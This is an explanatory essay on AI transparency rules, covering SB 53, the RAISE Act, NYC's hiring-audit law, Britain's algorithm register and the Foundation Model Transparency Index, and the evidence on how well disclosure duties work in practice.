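California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the largest AI models, those trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes the role of outside evaluators. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

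New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

Both laws address only the scrutiny of catastrophic risk. A developer can comply fully without being able to explain any of its model's outputs, and neither law gives a loan applicant any right to an explanation. Both also rely mostly on what developers report about themselves. Under SB 53, a developer can redact trade secrets and security details, as Anthropic did with METR's findings, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years. The law punishes false statements but doesn't provide for anyone to check the tests behind a report.

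Proposals in Congress would add that check. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. Both would let the government block dangerous models. Neither is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

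The table sorts the main duties by the purpose they mostly serve. It includes a New York City law on hiring software, which has produced some of the best evidence on what happens after such a law takes effect.

| Rule | Main duty | Who gets the information | Main purpose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Notices and labels | People who encounter the system or its output | Notice | In force |
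| AI Act, Articles 11 and 12 | Documentation and logs | Officials | Scrutiny | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Interpretable output and instructions | Deployers | Understanding | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation and a training summary | Officials, companies that build on the model, and the public | Scrutiny, with some understanding | In force |
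| US bank guidance | Effective challenge | The bank's own reviewers | Scrutiny | Current, but not enforceable |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Risk ratings, independent review and explainability suited to the use | Staff and the supervisor | Scrutiny and understanding, with some explanation | From May 2027 |
| SB 53 | Safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports | The public and the state | Scrutiny | In force |
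| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | The public and the state | Scrutiny | From January 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | A yearly bias audit, published in summary, and notice to applicants | Job applicants and the public | Scrutiny | In force |

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools.

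The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested which audit reports and notices a job seeker could find. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the team had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits.

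The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for example by counting for more than any other factor. So two employers can use the same software, but only one may have to publish an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it, and 23 of the 26 that replied to the team said it didn't. An employer that has published no audit might have no such tool, might never have heard of the law, or might be hiding a bad result, and outsiders can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

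Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that line, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. An employer's lawyers might well recommend not posting, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while publishing a ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

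In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled a later and larger collection, and the results looked worse. They spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, which covered 116 audits published up to November 2024. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although nearly all of those companies use software to manage job applications. The law doesn't cover all such software, so this gap doesn't measure the rate of evasion either.

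Many of the audits couldn't have shown whether an employer's tool was fair. In 83% of them, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 20 more people applied in the example above, and nobody recorded their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio 0.67. If it advanced all 20, the ratio would be 1. An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.8 whether its tool had a serious problem or none. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%.

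The law allows audits to use test data where there isn't enough real data, and at least one auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the record outsiders would need to see whether a tool was improving.

The city did little to find any of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city's enforcement agency had found one problem in 32 published audits; the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. When the staff tested the city's complaints line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right agency. The enforcement agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's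 recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

### Britain's register of algorithms

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that British public bodies use to describe their algorithms, how staff oversee them and what could go wrong. The government collects the records on one website.

Few public bodies took part at first. By March 2024, the government had made the standard mandatory for central departments. The register had seven records that month, and only eight of 32 organisations told the National Audit Office that they always or usually complied, according to Computer Weekly. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that the register had 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous year. *Designing transparency for government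 AI* (2026) puts the total at 125 and reports that departments met a target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools they had identified as of March 2025.

Making the register mandatory and setting a deadline evidently worked better than encouragement. But the target covered only tools that departments had themselves identified, and left out the many public bodies attached to those departments. A department that overlooked a tool, or decided it was out of scope, could still meet the target. The register shares this problem with New York's law, since nobody outside government knows how many records there should be.

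A longer register isn't necessarily more informative. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, with 409 systems. Das and Ahmed (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, argue that the design of such a register determines what officials can be held to account for, so it isn't a neutral picture of what a government does. Britain's records give more detail about each tool than a bare list would, but they describe the tool only in general. A claimant can learn from one that software helped to assess her benefit, but she would still have to ask the office why it refused her.

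Australia has tried leaving disclosure to each agency's own website. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the country's information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and could not tell from public information whether 17 of them (74%) did so. Some of those 17 may not have used their authority.

### Scores for model developers

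The best measure of how much AI model developers disclose is a yearly index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions, giving a point for each kind of information a company disclosed adequately, such as where its training data came from, how much energy training used, or which outsiders tested the model before release. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, gathered the information themselves for six that didn't, and let companies respond to their scores.

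The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models, and the effects of that use. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model, so readers can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorised answers.

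The average score has fallen since 2024 partly because the measure changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many questions, made others harder and added four companies, which scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. But some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

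Publishing a model's parameters didn't guarantee a good transparency score. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released open models but averaged only 30. IBM's high score suggests that companies are often secretive by choice, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may insist on disclosure.

The index can't show how well the newest laws work. It came out in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, and it counts only what companies disclose publicly. A company could give the EU's AI Office complete documentation and gain no points for it. Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than the others, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

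### The evidence is with the supplier

In New York, the employer must publish the audit, but most employers rent their hiring tools from software companies. According to Wright and colleagues, usually neither the employer nor its auditor has access to the tool's inner workings or its training data. The city chose to regulate employers because it has power over them, while many of the software companies are based elsewhere.

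To address this, the law lets an auditor pool data from many employers that use the same tool. An employer can then post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Suppose a tool scores candidates out of 100, and most employers interview everyone above 50, but one interviews only those above 90. The pooled audit may show that the tool treats groups fairly at 50, but at 90 it may select hardly any women. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it had posted.

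Banks also face this problem when they buy models. The American guidance says a bank should understand a model's design and check its results, even though the supplier may withhold its code, data or methods. The guidance gives banks no right to more than the supplier offers. A large bank can make access a condition of the contract, but a small one may have to accept the supplier's terms. Canada's guideline makes financial companies accountable for the models they buy. British ministers say that suppliers must provide enough information for the public register, with exemptions for commercially sensitive material, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

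The AI Act does more to pass evidence along the supply chain. Suppose a bank buys a credit-assessment system from a software company, which built it on a language model from a third company. The model's developer must tell the software company about the model's abilities and limits. The software company must then document the whole system and give the bank instructions. Article 25 also requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the software company needs. The bank must explain its decision to the applicant.

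Each company in the chain can pass on only what it knows. The developer can supply test results and describe its training data, but it can't say why the model rated one applicant's payslips as unreliable, because researchers can trace the mechanism behind only some outputs. A contract can't supply the missing explanation, so a bank that owes applicants specific reasons has to find out before it buys a model whether it will be able to give them.

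When the evidence does exist, it makes sense to put the duty on whoever holds it. A supplier could test its hiring tool at several cut-off scores and publish all the results, and each employer could add the figures for its own applicants. That would be cheaper than having hundreds of employers commission nearly identical audits, and applicants would learn more.

### Too heavy or too weak

Companies have reasonable complaints about these duties. Until the standards exist, a provider can spend heavily on complying with the AI Act and still not know whether it has succeeded. In Canada, financial companies asked for three years to prepare for the new guideline, but OSFI gave them about eighteen months. Documentation also costs a small company proportionately more than a large one, which is a good argument for thresholds like California's $500 million.

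New York's law also puts honest employers at a disadvantage. An employer that publishes a poor result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while a competitor that declares itself out of scope publishes nothing, and the city will probably never contact it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city. Nobody outside the company knows whether those tools were good or biased. If they were good, the law made hiring in New York slower or worse for no benefit, but if they were biased, it protected applicants better than any published audit did.

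The case that the duties are too weak has more evidence. Employers decide whether New York's law covers them, departments decide which tools belong on Britain's register, and Canadian banks will rate their own models. American banks can ignore the guidance on effective challenge without being criticised for it. The 17 potential problems found by the Comptroller show that officials' compliance checks have sometimes been poor. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to bring more openness on many of the subjects companies keep quiet about, which is a reason to consider requiring it.

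None of these studies measured compliance costs, so they can't show that the duties are cheap. They do show that a duty can be expensive for a company yet nearly useless to the public, as when an employer pays for an audit based on random numbers. Making that employer file more pages would only add to the waste. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send each audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish it in a standard format and keep the old versions. This would cost an employer very little, and it would have saved the researchers hundreds of hours of searching. To find employers that wrongly decide the law doesn't apply to them, the city would also need the power to ask employers which tools they use and to check the answers.
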